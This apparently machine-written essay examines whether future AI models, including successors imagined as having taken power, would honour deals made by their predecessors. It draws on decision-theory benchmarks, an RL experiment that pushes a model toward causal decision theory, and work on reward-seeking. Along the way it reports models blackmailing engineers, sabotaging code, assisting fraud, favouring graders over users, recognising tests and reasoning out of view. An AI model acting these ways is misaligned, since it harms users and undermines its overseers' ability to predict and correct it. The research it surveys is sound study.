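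Strong models answer nearly all the capability questions correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 98% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Any two models that score 98% must give the same answer to at least 96% of the questions, so the best models have more or less converged in what they know about decision theory. They may still act differently, just as a priest and an atheist could both score 98% in an exam on Catholic doctrine and live by different beliefs.

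The capability questions make up 20% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a combined score for reasoning about questions that experiments and proofs can't settle. Another 20% comes from a test of whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent with each other. The remaining 60% comes from LMCA, in which models rate 1,461 arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. According to Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its ratings and those of human experts.

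LMCA has some bearing on convergence, because models that agree closely enough with the same experts must also agree to some extent with each other. If two models' ratings each have a correlation of ρ with the experts', their correlation with each other is at least 2ρ² − 1. This lower bound is about zero at ρ = 0.7 and 0.445 at ρ = 0.85. Cooper and colleagues think 0.85 is about the highest correlation with the experts that any model could reach, because human ratings are noisy. The best models are still well short of that. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the overall index with 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91.

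### A trend away from causal decision theory

In DTBench's 2026 results, models with higher capability scores also reject causal decision theory more often when asked for their own view. The correlation is 0.8 across all models and 0.78 excluding Anthropic's models. It differs a lot between the two developers in the table. The table also gives the correlation of models' attitude toward the theory with release date and with scores on TextArena, a benchmark in which models play text-based games.

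| Rejection of CDT compared with | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| DTBench capability score | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| TextArena score | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Release date | 0.97 (flagship models) | 0.45 |

Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in attitude that is associated with each measure. For the DTBench capability score, that share is about 94% among Anthropic's models and about 30% among OpenAI's.

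The striking correlation of 0.97 is easy to overinterpret. A developer's models improve at almost everything with each release, so anything else that changes steadily over the same period will also correlate with capability. The models are also not independent, since each company reuses much of its data and methods. Ten Claude models that fall on a line are therefore weaker evidence of convergence than ten unrelated agents who all thought hard and reached the same view.

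Anthropic has found the same pattern in its own tests. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 4.7, describes the points on the company's graph as almost a straight line. Anthropic reports the link again in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. The card also reports that when a model spends more computation on thinking before it answers, it does better on the capability questions and agrees with EDT more. DTBench's makers looked for this effect in the newest models, but their results were too noisy to support much of a conclusion, partly because extra thinking hardly raises capability scores that are already so high.

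The public record is patchy after that. The contents pages of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 have no heading for decision theory, and neither do those of the system cards for Claude Opus 5 and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

A steep trend toward EDT answers means that successive models differ, which is a problem for anyone hoping that a successor will decide as its predecessor did. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a predecessor gives the EDT answer to 60% of the attitude questions and its successor gives it to 90%. They can agree on at most 70% of the questions, and they agree on 58% if their answers are otherwise unrelated. Two successors from rival companies that both give the EDT answer 90% of the time agree on at least 80%. A shared trend can therefore bring strong models closer to each other while taking each one further from the model that made the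 deal. The problem goes away once the scores level off, because neighbouring generations then have similar scores.

Two models with similar scores can still decide differently. If each gives the EDT answer 80% of the time, they might agree on every question or on as few as 60% of them. To measure how alike they are, one has to compare their answers question by question and subtract the agreement expected by chance, given their overall rates.

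### What could be behind the trend

The simplest explanation is that models' attitudes stay the same and models just get better at acting on them. Suppose every model favours EDT, but weak ones often misunderstand the scenario and choose between two answers at random. A model that understands 60% of the scenarios will give the EDT answer 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% of the time. One that understands 98% will give it 99% of the time, so the scores show a trend even though the models' views are the same.

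The DTBench paper tests this with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two answers someone will give. It groups the questions that share a scenario, then checks whether a model's general capability still helps predict its attitude in a scenario after accounting for how well it answered the capability questions about that scenario. General capability does still help, which is evidence against the explanation that it predicts attitude only because more capable models understand the scenarios better. The result may not rule out that explanation, because a handful of questions is a rough measure of how well a model understands a scenario, and general capability could reflect understanding that those questions miss.

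Better reasoning may itself lead models away from CDT. Anthropic's result about thinking time is the best evidence for this, because thinking for longer changes neither a model's weights nor its training text. But the model could use the extra time to recall arguments from that text or work out which answer the examiner expects, as well as to reason about the problem.

*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a forum post, suggests that models may have converged on one-boxing because it is correct, or because whatever produces that view also makes a model right about other things. It also offers a rival explanation, that human raters reward one-boxing during training because it sounds thoughtful and cooperative. Among philosophers, decision theorists favour two-boxing far more than others do, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Greater expertise therefore goes with two-boxing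 among people but with one-boxing among models, so at most one of these trends can be leading towards the truth.

The models may also be repeating what they have read. A comment on the forum post *Every major LLM endorses Newcomb one-boxing* points out that some of them call Newcomb's predictor "Omega" and frame the problem as CDT against EDT. Both habits are more common among writers on LessWrong than among philosophers in general. The reply was that models drawing on LessWrong should also mention functional decision theory (FDT) or updateless decision theory, which none of the quoted answers did. Newer models often mention these theories. At its highest effort setting, Mythos 5 brings up FDT in most of its answers to the attitude questions.

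Shared training text probably explains where models get many of their arguments. It explains the trend less well, because weaker models and OpenAI's models were trained on much of the same internet text. Some observers suspect that Anthropic trains more heavily on LessWrong, or on text influenced by it. That would fit the gap between 0.97 and 0.55, but it is only a guess.

Another possibility is *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. If several companies have distilled Claude, their models may have copied its attitudes too. The correlation barely falls when Anthropic's models are left out, but this is weak evidence against distillation, because any models trained on Claude's outputs are still in the sample. A better test would be whether the same trend holds among models whose developers can show they did no distilling.

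Distillation within one company could help with inherited deals, because a successor trained on its predecessor's outputs might pick up the predecessor's way of deciding. Anthropic trained both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 partly on synthetic data from other models, but it does not specify which models, or whether any of the data involved decisions of this kind.

A model's answers may also reflect deference to philosophers. On PhilBench, another set of philosophical questions for language models, Fable 5 takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem under the default wording. It takes one box when the prompt tells it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position.

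Deference to philosophers can't explain the trend, because it would push models toward CDT and, if anything, hide some of their dislike of it. The effect might be large, because models seem to exaggerate how much experts agree. When seven models tried to answer as 277 real philosophers would, they produced far more agreement than the philosophers themselves had shown, partly because the models assumed that specialists in a field mostly think alike. The second answer also may not be Fable 5's real opinion, because telling a model to ignore the consensus is a fairly strong hint that the person asking would like a different answer.

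Claude might instead be deferring to what it guesses Anthropic would want it to think. The PhilBench prompt mentions only philosophers, so it doesn't test this. A better test would be to tell the model that its developer favours CDT and see whether its answers change.

If the trend comes from better reasoning, a successor should apply the same reasoning to an unpaid debt that nobody has written about. If it comes from deference, the successor's decision depends largely on whom it defers to by then, and a model that has just taken power may not defer to anyone. Growing capability also doesn't fix a model's attitude permanently, since training Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself made it more sympathetic to CDT.

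### The missing questions about old debts

A successor that rejects CDT might still refuse to pay what it owes, as an ordinary EDT agent does once it has the money. To predict whether a successor will honour an old deal, people need to know which alternative to CDT it favours, and DTBench was not built to measure that.

Members of the DTBench team say in comments under *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that EDT and FDT give the same answer to almost all of the attitude questions, so the trend fits a move towards either theory equally well. The benchmark has very few smoking-lesion cases, which might otherwise separate the two theories, because defenders of EDT deny that it advises against smoking in realistic versions. It does include a few questions, such as the desert hitchhiker, the predictor's letter and counterfactual mugging, in which an ordinary EDT agent and an updateless agent choose differently.

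The team also found 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the EDT answer over repeated runs, excluding some whose answers also depend on other things. (One excluded question asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her code will make an agent behave more like a CDT agent. Opus 4.7 said no every time, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone might say no for many other reasons.) On 13 of the 17, EDT and FDT recommend the same thing, so Opus 4.7 was disagreeing with both. Updateless theories differ from ordinary EDT on only two. Opus 4.7 therefore looks more like a model that mostly rejects CDT, though not entirely consistently, than like an FDT agent whose answers a crude test had mislabelled.

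Mythos 5 shows clearer signs of favouring FDT. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave the answer they shared. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it gave FDT's answer in ten. If it had chosen at random, the chance of it doing so at least ten times would have been about 2%, though some of the transcripts may be about the same question. Anthropic suggests that the apparent trend towards EDT may really be a trend towards FDT, which agrees with EDT on most of the benchmark.

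This is more encouraging than the Opus 4.7 result, but none of those 12 transcripts is about a debt. In all of them, FDT agreed with CDT. On an old debt, FDT disagrees with both CDT and ordinary EDT, at least if people's decision depended on what the successor would do. A model could match Mythos 5's record by taking one box when asked about boxes and refusing to pay when asked about suspicious letters, and still keep the money it owes. The benchmark's scoring doesn't help much either, because it classes each answer as agreeing with EDT, CDT, both or neither. A hitchhiker who pays the driver would presumably be classed as "neither", along with confused answers.

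The DTBench team tentatively plans to measure updatelessness separately, which mainly requires more questions on which EDT and updateless theories disagree. They don't expect to separate FDT from an updateless version of EDT, because it is hard to construct a case where everyone agrees that the two differ. This hardly matters for an inherited deal, since both would honor it under the same conditions.

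### Whether stated views predict conduct

Models answer far more uniformly when asked outright which decision theory is correct. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. A model with a 3% chance of answering differently would give 100 identical answers less than 5% of the time. Fable 5 often added that it favoured the broader family of theories discussed on LessWrong. Opus 4.7 says no when asked whether it endorses EDT.

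Two models from rival companies named the same decision theory every time they were asked, which is the best example so far of convergence on a decision theory. That theory could lead a successor to repay. It's much less clear that the answer predicts what either model would do.

Fable 5 endorses FDT in one conversation, but under PhilBench's default wording it takes both boxes, against FDT's best-known recommendation. Anyone relying on the endorsement has to explain why a successor deciding about a debt would follow the theory Fable 5 endorsed rather than decide as Fable 5 did on PhilBench.

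Models also recognise the test problems. In one transcript that Anthropic prints, Mythos 5 gives a reasonable argument for refusing in the $100 million letter problem, then identifies the problem as one from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. It notes that they argue for refusing and that "the expected answer" is no. Anthropic says the model's awareness of being tested may have played some part. A successor that owes people a share of its winnings won't find its situation in a paper with a recommended answer, or if it does, nobody will be grading its response.

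A model also gives up nothing by endorsing FDT in a questionnaire, whereas acting on FDT means giving something up after every selfish reason to do so has gone. Even a sincere FDT agent may refuse to give it up if it decides that people would have accepted the deal whatever it was going to do.

An experiment could come closer to a real inherited deal without waiting for a dangerous model. Researchers could give an older model a budget for a long task and have it promise another party part of the final balance in return for help. A newer model would then take over the task, with records showing that the help had arrived, and the researchers would see whether it paid. They could also vary whether the other party had any way of predicting the newer model's behaviour. This should matter to an FDT agent, but not to a model that pays out of ordinary honesty or because paying is what assistants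 do.

### Shared mistakes and shared preferences

Other research covers similarity between models in general but doesn't test decision theory. One assumption in the argument for convergence was that mistakes vary more than correct answers do. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, random mistakes would match only a third of the time.

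Shared mistakes make weak models agree more often than in the earlier calculations. In the ten-option example, if two models are each right 60% of the time and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, their agreement rises from about 38% to about 46%. For two models that are each right 95% of the time, it stays at about 90%, because they are rarely wrong together. So the gap between weak and strong pairs shrinks a little but remains large.

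Kim and colleagues also found that models sharing a developer or an architecture make more similar errors. This is mildly good news for inherited deals, since a predecessor and its successor usually share at least the developer. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

Similarly, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more alike as capability grows. Their measure of similarity removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and it accounts for the probability each model gives to each option, not only its final choice. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

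The two papers support a kind of convergence that the argument from better reasoning did not predict. Strong models share their remaining mistakes as well as their correct answers, which suggests that common training data is partly responsible. The cause of the shared mistakes might not matter to an EDT agent, but an FDT agent has to ask whether two models make the same mistake because they reason in the same faulty way or because they memorised the same false sentence. Multiple-choice exams don't distinguish these causes, and very few of their questions are about what to do.

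Models' preferences have also been getting closer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility function to each model's choices, which assigns every outcome a number for how much the model values it. These functions fitted the choices of larger models better, and they were more alike among more capable models.

That is convergence of goals, or of stated goals, and it doesn't help when each model wants resources or safety for itself. Even if a predecessor and its successor want the same thing for the world, the other parties to a deal gain nothing from the similarity unless the successor also values meeting its obligations to them.

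Strong models also still differ in how they handle moral conflicts. In results from Philosophy Bench (a different test from PhilBench), reported in The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, xAI's Grok 4.2 carries out ethically charged requests that other models refuse, with little reflection on whether it should. OpenAI's GPT-5 family makes the fewest outright mistakes, at 12.8%, but mostly avoids moral language and relies on what the user wants. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changes its position more than the others when the system prompt steers it. These differences are evidence against the idea that capable models are converging on everything. A successor whose approach to ethics changes with a few lines in its system prompt would also be hard to predict from its predecessor, since the two will probably run under different prompts.

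### Copies that do not match themselves

A single model can also decide differently from one attempt to the next. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into *bias*, which is consistent across attempts, and *variance*, which changes between them. It measures incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. Across the tasks and models in the study, errors became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of size was mixed, but in several settings larger, more capable models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

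Incoherence limits how often any two models' choices can match. Suppose a successor would keep a deal in 80% of runs and break it in the rest, depending on random choices made while writing out its reasoning. Two of its runs would match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Even a predecessor that always keeps the deal would match it only 80% of the time. If people can predict the predecessor no better than in the earlier 0.9 and 0.8 example, this 80% match rate caps the price at just under 7% of the gain.

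This also slightly complicates Anthropic's finding that longer thinking raises agreement with EDT. Longer thinking may shift a model's average answer in a predictable direction while making its remaining errors less predictable. A DTBench question takes a few minutes of thought at most, but a successor deciding what to do with an enormous gain could think for as long as it liked. The studies of long tasks give some reason to expect decisions to vary more in that case.

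The consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index gives similar evidence. One instance of a model estimates how likely A is, and another estimates how likely it is that A and B are both true. The second probability should never be higher than the first. Cooper and colleagues report that even the best models still fall well below the test's maximum score. So two copies of a model with identical weights can hold inconsistent beliefs.

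Games offer evidence closer to actual behavior, though most published ones involve older models. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Long and Teplica had models play a repeated game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot. They told some models that they were playing another AI and others that they were playing themselves. What the models were told affected how much they cooperated, but this doesn't show that they judged their choices to be correlated with a copy's. Even before its extra training, Kimi K2.6's willingness to cooperate with a copy varied with how the same dilemma was described.

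*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied small societies made up entirely of copies of one model. Members could give away resources that were worth more to the recipient, and new members learned from the most successful members of the previous generation. Societies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than those of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which in turn did better than those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Results also varied between runs with the same model. Evidently, being grouped with copies of itself was not enough to make GPT-4o cooperate.

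In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments between models from the same three companies. Google's models exploited opponents that were too cooperative and punished those that defected. OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this lost them many points. Anthropic's were the quickest to cooperate again after an opponent defected.

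In a repeated game, even a CDT agent would often cooperate, because the other side can retaliate in the next round. To isolate correlation, researchers would need a single round with no communication, real differences in payoff, and opponents that range from an exact copy to the previous version to a rival company's model. If models cooperate because they think their choices are linked, they should cooperate less as the opponent becomes less similar. The drop in cooperation when a model faces its immediate predecessor instead of an exact copy would be more useful for judging what a deal is worth than any of the correlations from DTBench.

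## Checking how new training changes a model's decision theory

A successor differs from its predecessor in training as well as ability, and training alone can change a model's views about decision theory. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (August 2026) showed this with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

"RL" is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each a single-round prisoner's dilemma between Kimi and another instance with the same weights and prompt. Half used the payoffs of the copy dilemma, and in the other half, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 instead of 2. In one prompt, two vendors at a one-day fair each decide whether to hold or slash their price. In another, both copies write a haiku,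 and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. No prompt contained words like "prisoner" or "decision theory", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

At each training step, Kimi made 16 attempts at every prompt, or 512 in all. Its behaviour stopped changing after 70 steps, or about 36,000 attempts.

Kimi's written reasoning on the vendor prompt shows that during training it came to draw the opposite conclusion from facing a copy. At the start, Kimi wrote that slashing the price pays more whatever the other vendor does, but it decided to hold because a copy would reach the same answer and two vendors who hold do better than two who slash. Halfway through training it still held its price. At step 70 it again wrote that the copy reasons identically, but concluded that both would slash.

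### Why the scoring favours defection

The researchers scored each attempt by its average payoff against the other 15 attempts at the same prompt, then subtracted the group's average score. Training made attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose *k* of the 16 attempts cooperate under the copy dilemma's payoffs. A cooperator gets 1 from each of the *k* − 1 other cooperators and loses 1 against each of the 16 − *k* defectors, for a total of 2*k* − 17. A defector gets 2 from each of the *k* cooperators and nothing from the other defectors, for a total of 2*k*. However many attempts cooperate, a defector scores 17 points more than a cooperator, or about 1.13 more per opponent.

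| Cooperators among the 16 | Score of each cooperator | Score of each defector | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | none present | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | none present | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Defectors earn more than cooperators in every mixed group, so training moves the model down the table. Groups with more defectors earn less, so average earnings fall from near 1 towards 0.

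If an attempt cooperates with probability *x* and the others cooperate with probability *p*, its expected score is 2*p* − *x*, because cooperating lowers its score by 1 and the others' cooperation raises it by 2. A model that became more cooperative would raise *x* and *p* together and score higher. But the 16 attempts all benefit about equally from each other's cooperation, so comparing their scores cancels the 2*p* and leaves only the 1-point loss from cooperating.

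When every attempt in a group cooperates, they all score the group average, so training doesn't change the model. But universal cooperation doesn't last if the model ever defects, because a lone defector among 15 cooperators scores 2 against a group average of 0.94, and training makes that attempt more likely.

The researchers could have scored attempts by pairing them at random. A group of four might then by luck have matched two cooperators with each other and two defectors with each other, and the cooperators would have scored higher. But the researchers expect the exact scoring method to affect how fast and how smoothly the model learns, but not where it ends up.

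### What changed outside the games

The researchers then asked Kimi, with no game in sight, which decision theory it thinks is correct. Over 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the original. (When Kimi named something else, it was mostly FDT or an updateless theory, not EDT as such.)

They also gave both versions the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, the benchmark on which stronger models have been moving away from CDT. Twenty-four answers moved from EDT to CDT, and two moved the other way. If both directions were equally likely, at least 24 of the 26 would move towards CDT about once in 190,000 tries. The net shift of 22 answers towards CDT was about 32% of the answers that had originally matched only EDT.

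Only three of the 24 were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, and some were abstract questions with no game. So Kimi had not merely memorised the right move for one kind of puzzle. It also still answered nearly 90% of the benchmark's factual questions correctly, which shows that it had not lost its knowledge of decision theory.

One more answer moved to CDT from "neither", so at least 27 of the 130 changed. The two versions of Kimi agree on at most 79% of the questions, although they share almost all of their training. Some of the disagreement is chance, since a model can answer the same question differently twice. Still, a predecessor and its successor usually have far more than 70 steps of training between them.

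The shift was also uneven across questions. Asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against one's twin, Kimi said yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. Asked whether LessWrong *recommends* irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it said no every time, before and after. In its reasoning, it talked itself into the forum's usual view that cooperating is rational. On a DTBench question that mentions the forum's preference for one-boxing, the share of CDT answers rose from 11.8% to 25.4%. A model in this state doesn't really have a single opinion, and how it handled an old debt might depend on who described the debt to it.

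The researchers trained only one model, in a setting designed to make the effect as easy as possible to see. They think it very unlikely that a company would train a commercial model on dilemmas this close to the textbook case. More ordinary training with several agents might push models in the same direction, more weakly and with more noise, but there could be much more of it. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be there, and later training might easily override it.

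### What a learner can settle on

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues had already proved a similar result for simpler learners in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). These *value-based* learners keep a running estimate of how much reward each action brings and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. A learner's policy is its set of probabilities for taking each action. Bell and colleagues showed that if such a learner keeps trying every action and its policy settles, it must settle on a *ratifiable* policy. Under a ratifiable policy, every action the agent might take is the best one available, given that the agent is following that policy.

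Their version of Newcomb's problem shows why this is a restriction. The predictor knows the learner's policy but not what the learner will do on a particular occasion. If the learner takes only the opaque box with probability *p*, that box holds 10 with probability *p* and is otherwise empty. The other box always holds 5.

| Probability of taking one box | Average from one box | Average from both boxes | Average from the policy |
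|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Taking both boxes is worth 5 more in every row, so the learner takes both more and more often, and its average falls from 10 to 5. Its estimates are correct throughout. At 90%, for example, taking both boxes does bring 14 and taking one brings 9. But the learner never estimates how changing its policy would change both payoffs. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy, and it has the lowest average in the table.

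A learner that always took one box and never experimented could stay there, like a group of 16 cooperators with no defector among them.

The proof also covers the game Kimi played. When an agent plays against an opponent that follows the same policy, a policy is ratifiable only if neither side could gain by changing alone. In the copy dilemma, only defection meets that condition. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models, which are not value-based learners of this kind, but the arithmetic of Kimi's scores leads to much the same result. Oesterheld and co-authors suggested in 2024 that language models trained in such settings might come to favour CDT more broadly, and the Kimi experiment is early evidence that they can.

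Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach CDT, though. Suppose the predictor responds to the learner's *actual* choice and is right 90% of the time. Taking one box then brings 9 on average and taking both brings 6, so the same learner learns to take one. The result depends on whether the rest of the world varies with each choice or only with the general tendency behind it. Two copies of a language model normally sample their words independently, so only the tendency connects them. If the researchers had given both copies the same random draws, every cooperator would have met a cooperator and scored 1, every defector would have scored 0, and training would have rewarded cooperation.

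Bell and colleagues think that situations partly like Newcomb's problem are common wherever AI systems deal with people. Their example is a driverless car that learns whether to drive cautiously. If it chooses a style at random each morning, other drivers treat it the same on both kinds of day, and it learns that caution works better. Once drivers know that this sort of car is always cautious, they cut in front of it. The car can't discover this drawback by comparing its cautious days with its other days.

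A reputation for paying debts has the same structure. If training compared single payments with single refusals, refusing would always leave the model richer, but the comparison would leave out the deals offered only to models that pay their debts.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In a version of Death in Damascus where Death predicts the policy, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. One standard kind of learner always gives nearly all its probability to a single option, so it can never settle on that policy. Two generations of such a system might decide differently just because their training stopped at different moments.

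### Whether richer training brings models together

Kimi was scored only on its move, or on whether a haiku had a river in it, and never on its opinion of CDT, but that opinion changed along with the moves. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this mechanism in general and shows that the spread of a trait in reinforcement learning follows the Price equation, which biologists use for evolution. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency is proportional to the covariance between having the trait and reproducing well. In training, scoring well takes the place of reproducing well.

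For example, in a group with 12 cooperators and 4 defectors, each cooperator scores −0.28 and each defector +0.85 relative to the group average. Suppose three of the defectors relied on the argument that defecting yields more whatever the other side does, and three of the cooperators stated the argument before rejecting it. The six attempts that contain the argument average +0.28, and the ten without it average −0.17. Training therefore makes the model more likely to use the argument, even though the scoring doesn't check for it and half of the attempts containing it ended in cooperation. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely matched real training runs that used a method closely related to Kimi's.

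So a model's decision theory can depend on which environments its developer happened to train it in. Two companies that use different environments could end up with models that decide differently in the hitchhiker problem, and so could one company in different years. This seems to be a reason to expect divergence, though the variety within each company's training may make models more alike.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a formal account of the pressures that make traits more common during training. It predicts that if developers spread the same amount of computing power over a wider variety of environments, training will favour strategies that work in all of them. If 10,000 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that helps in only one of them has 1,000 chances to become more common, while a strategy that helps everywhere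 has 10,000. With a thousand environments, the trick has ten chances and the general strategy still has 10,000.

Safety researchers worry most about the general strategy of *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what will earn a high score and does that. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, presents a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough.

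If that holds for real models, companies that never coordinated could produce successors with the same general strategy. This convergence wouldn't come from better reasoning about Newcomb's problem, and it might not help anyone who is owed money. In Kimi's games, a model trying to raise its score on the current attempt would do so by defecting, and Mallen (2026) has argued that reward-seeking models trained in settings like that are likely to generalise towards CDT. Strong models might then converge on a theory that gives them no reason to pay. Published results on models' attitudes have so far shown the opposite trend, perhaps because companies haven't done much training of this kind, or because other parts of the training outweigh it.

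The evidence that real training produces reward-seeking is also mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. One failed replication from a training course doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that the tendency towards reward-seeking varies across models and training recipes.

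A model's initial behaviour can matter as much as what it trains on. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a behaviour that is already common has more chances to be rewarded and so becomes more common still. A coordination game from Bell and colleagues shows how this could make two similar models diverge. An agent and an opponent with the same policy each choose A or B. They get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If the agent chooses A with probability *p*, the expected reward is 2*p* for A and 1 − *p* for B, so A is better only when *p* is above one-third. Under the same training, a model that starts at 40% will drift towards always choosing A, and one that starts at 30% will drift towards always choosing B.

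Training may also leave one model with several ways of deciding. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies from its earlier training data for different problems. A successor might therefore defect when a situation looks like a market but keep its word when it looks like a promise. Whether it honored an inherited deal would then depend on which of the two the deal resembled, and a change in the training text between generations could change how it treated the deal.

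### How far trained values carry over

A developer might try training each generation of models to honour its predecessors' deals. Whether this would work depends on how far the training generalises beyond its examples, and Anthropic's 2026 findings on that are mixed.

The more encouraging results are in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes attempts to stop Claude models from doing things like blackmailing engineers in fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour on one such test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

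Training a model on reasons seems to generalize better than training it on examples. That might explain how 32 small games could change Kimi's answers to abstract questions, since Kimi wrote out a general argument in each attempt and training strengthened the arguments along with the moves. It also suggests that a developer who wants a successor to honor the deals it inherits should teach it the reasons for honoring them as well as showing it examples.

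Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. They trained several versions of a small Claude model this way, some better behaved than others at the start. The better-behaved versions stayed ahead throughout. But the training aimed at harmlessness, so it didn't conflict with what the models had already learned. A habit of repaying would face a much harder test, because it would have to survive training in which refusing to repay scores higher.

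The effect of fine-tuning can also depend on the training that came before it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents discussing the specification of how they should behave, before the usual fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. So a company that reuses its fine-tuning data from one generation to the next can't assume that both generations learned the same thing from it.

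By December, Anthropic's interpretability team sounded less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the finding by Kutasov and colleagues, who showed only that some kinds of training carry over. For decision theory in particular, the Kimi experiment is nearly the only evidence. Its effect spread to many kinds of question but seemed weaker when a question mentioned LessWrong.

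### Checks between generations

The easiest precaution is to ask a model the same attitude questions before and after every stage of training. That would show which stage caused a shift, which comparing two finished models can't do. The answers should also be compared with those of the predecessor that made the deal, because small shifts add up. If each of five stages changes 5% of the answers, the final model may disagree with the original on up to a quarter of them.

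One answer per question is too few. On the question about LessWrong's preference for one-boxing, 20 samples before training and 20 after would have produced about two CDT answers and then about five, a difference that could easily be luck. About 1,000 samples each time produced 118 and then 253, which is very unlikely to be luck. It would also help to word each question in several ways, and to ask the same version the whole set twice to see how many answers change without further training. Including the factual questions would show whether training had changed the model's decision theory or just confused it.

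Even a perfect record on familiar questions might not show how a model will decide in new situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four further kinds of failure in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, a year after researchers first reported the blackmail scenarios. Tests of decision theory therefore need new scenarios too, and some should involve debts, since the standard puzzles rarely do. Disguising a puzzle may not be enough, given how easily Kimi saw through the haiku.

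A useful variation would be to tell a model in some trials that its copy uses the same random draws, and in others that the copy draws independently. An EDT agent that doesn't already know what it will do has more reason to cooperate in the first case, while a CDT agent has no reason to cooperate in either. If a model cooperates equally often in both, it probably isn't responding to the correlation.

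Developers will also want to read the model's reasoning, as the Kimi researchers did, but they may learn less from it as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

If the checks find a shift, the developer can try to reverse it. The Kimi researchers propose a contest in which one team builds realistic training that makes a model favour CDT and another team tries to prevent or undo the effect. In their sketch, the defenders could start by teaching the model to follow whatever policy it would want all its copies to follow. With the copy dilemma's payoffs, that means always cooperating, so there would be no defections for training to reward. The attackers could respond by raising the reward for defecting against a cooperator from 2 to 4. The best shared policy would then be to cooperate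 only 75% of the time, and training could reinforce the remaining defections until the model always defects. The defenders might then give the model a random number generator so that it can stick to 75%. In half of the original prompts, the attackers wouldn't need to change the payoffs, because the reward for defecting is already 10 and the best shared policy is to cooperate only about 56% of the time.

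The defenders could also instruct the model to follow CDT during these games, hoping it would link the behaviour to the instruction and stop behaving that way afterwards. The researchers warn that the instruction could backfire by causing the defections that training then rewards.

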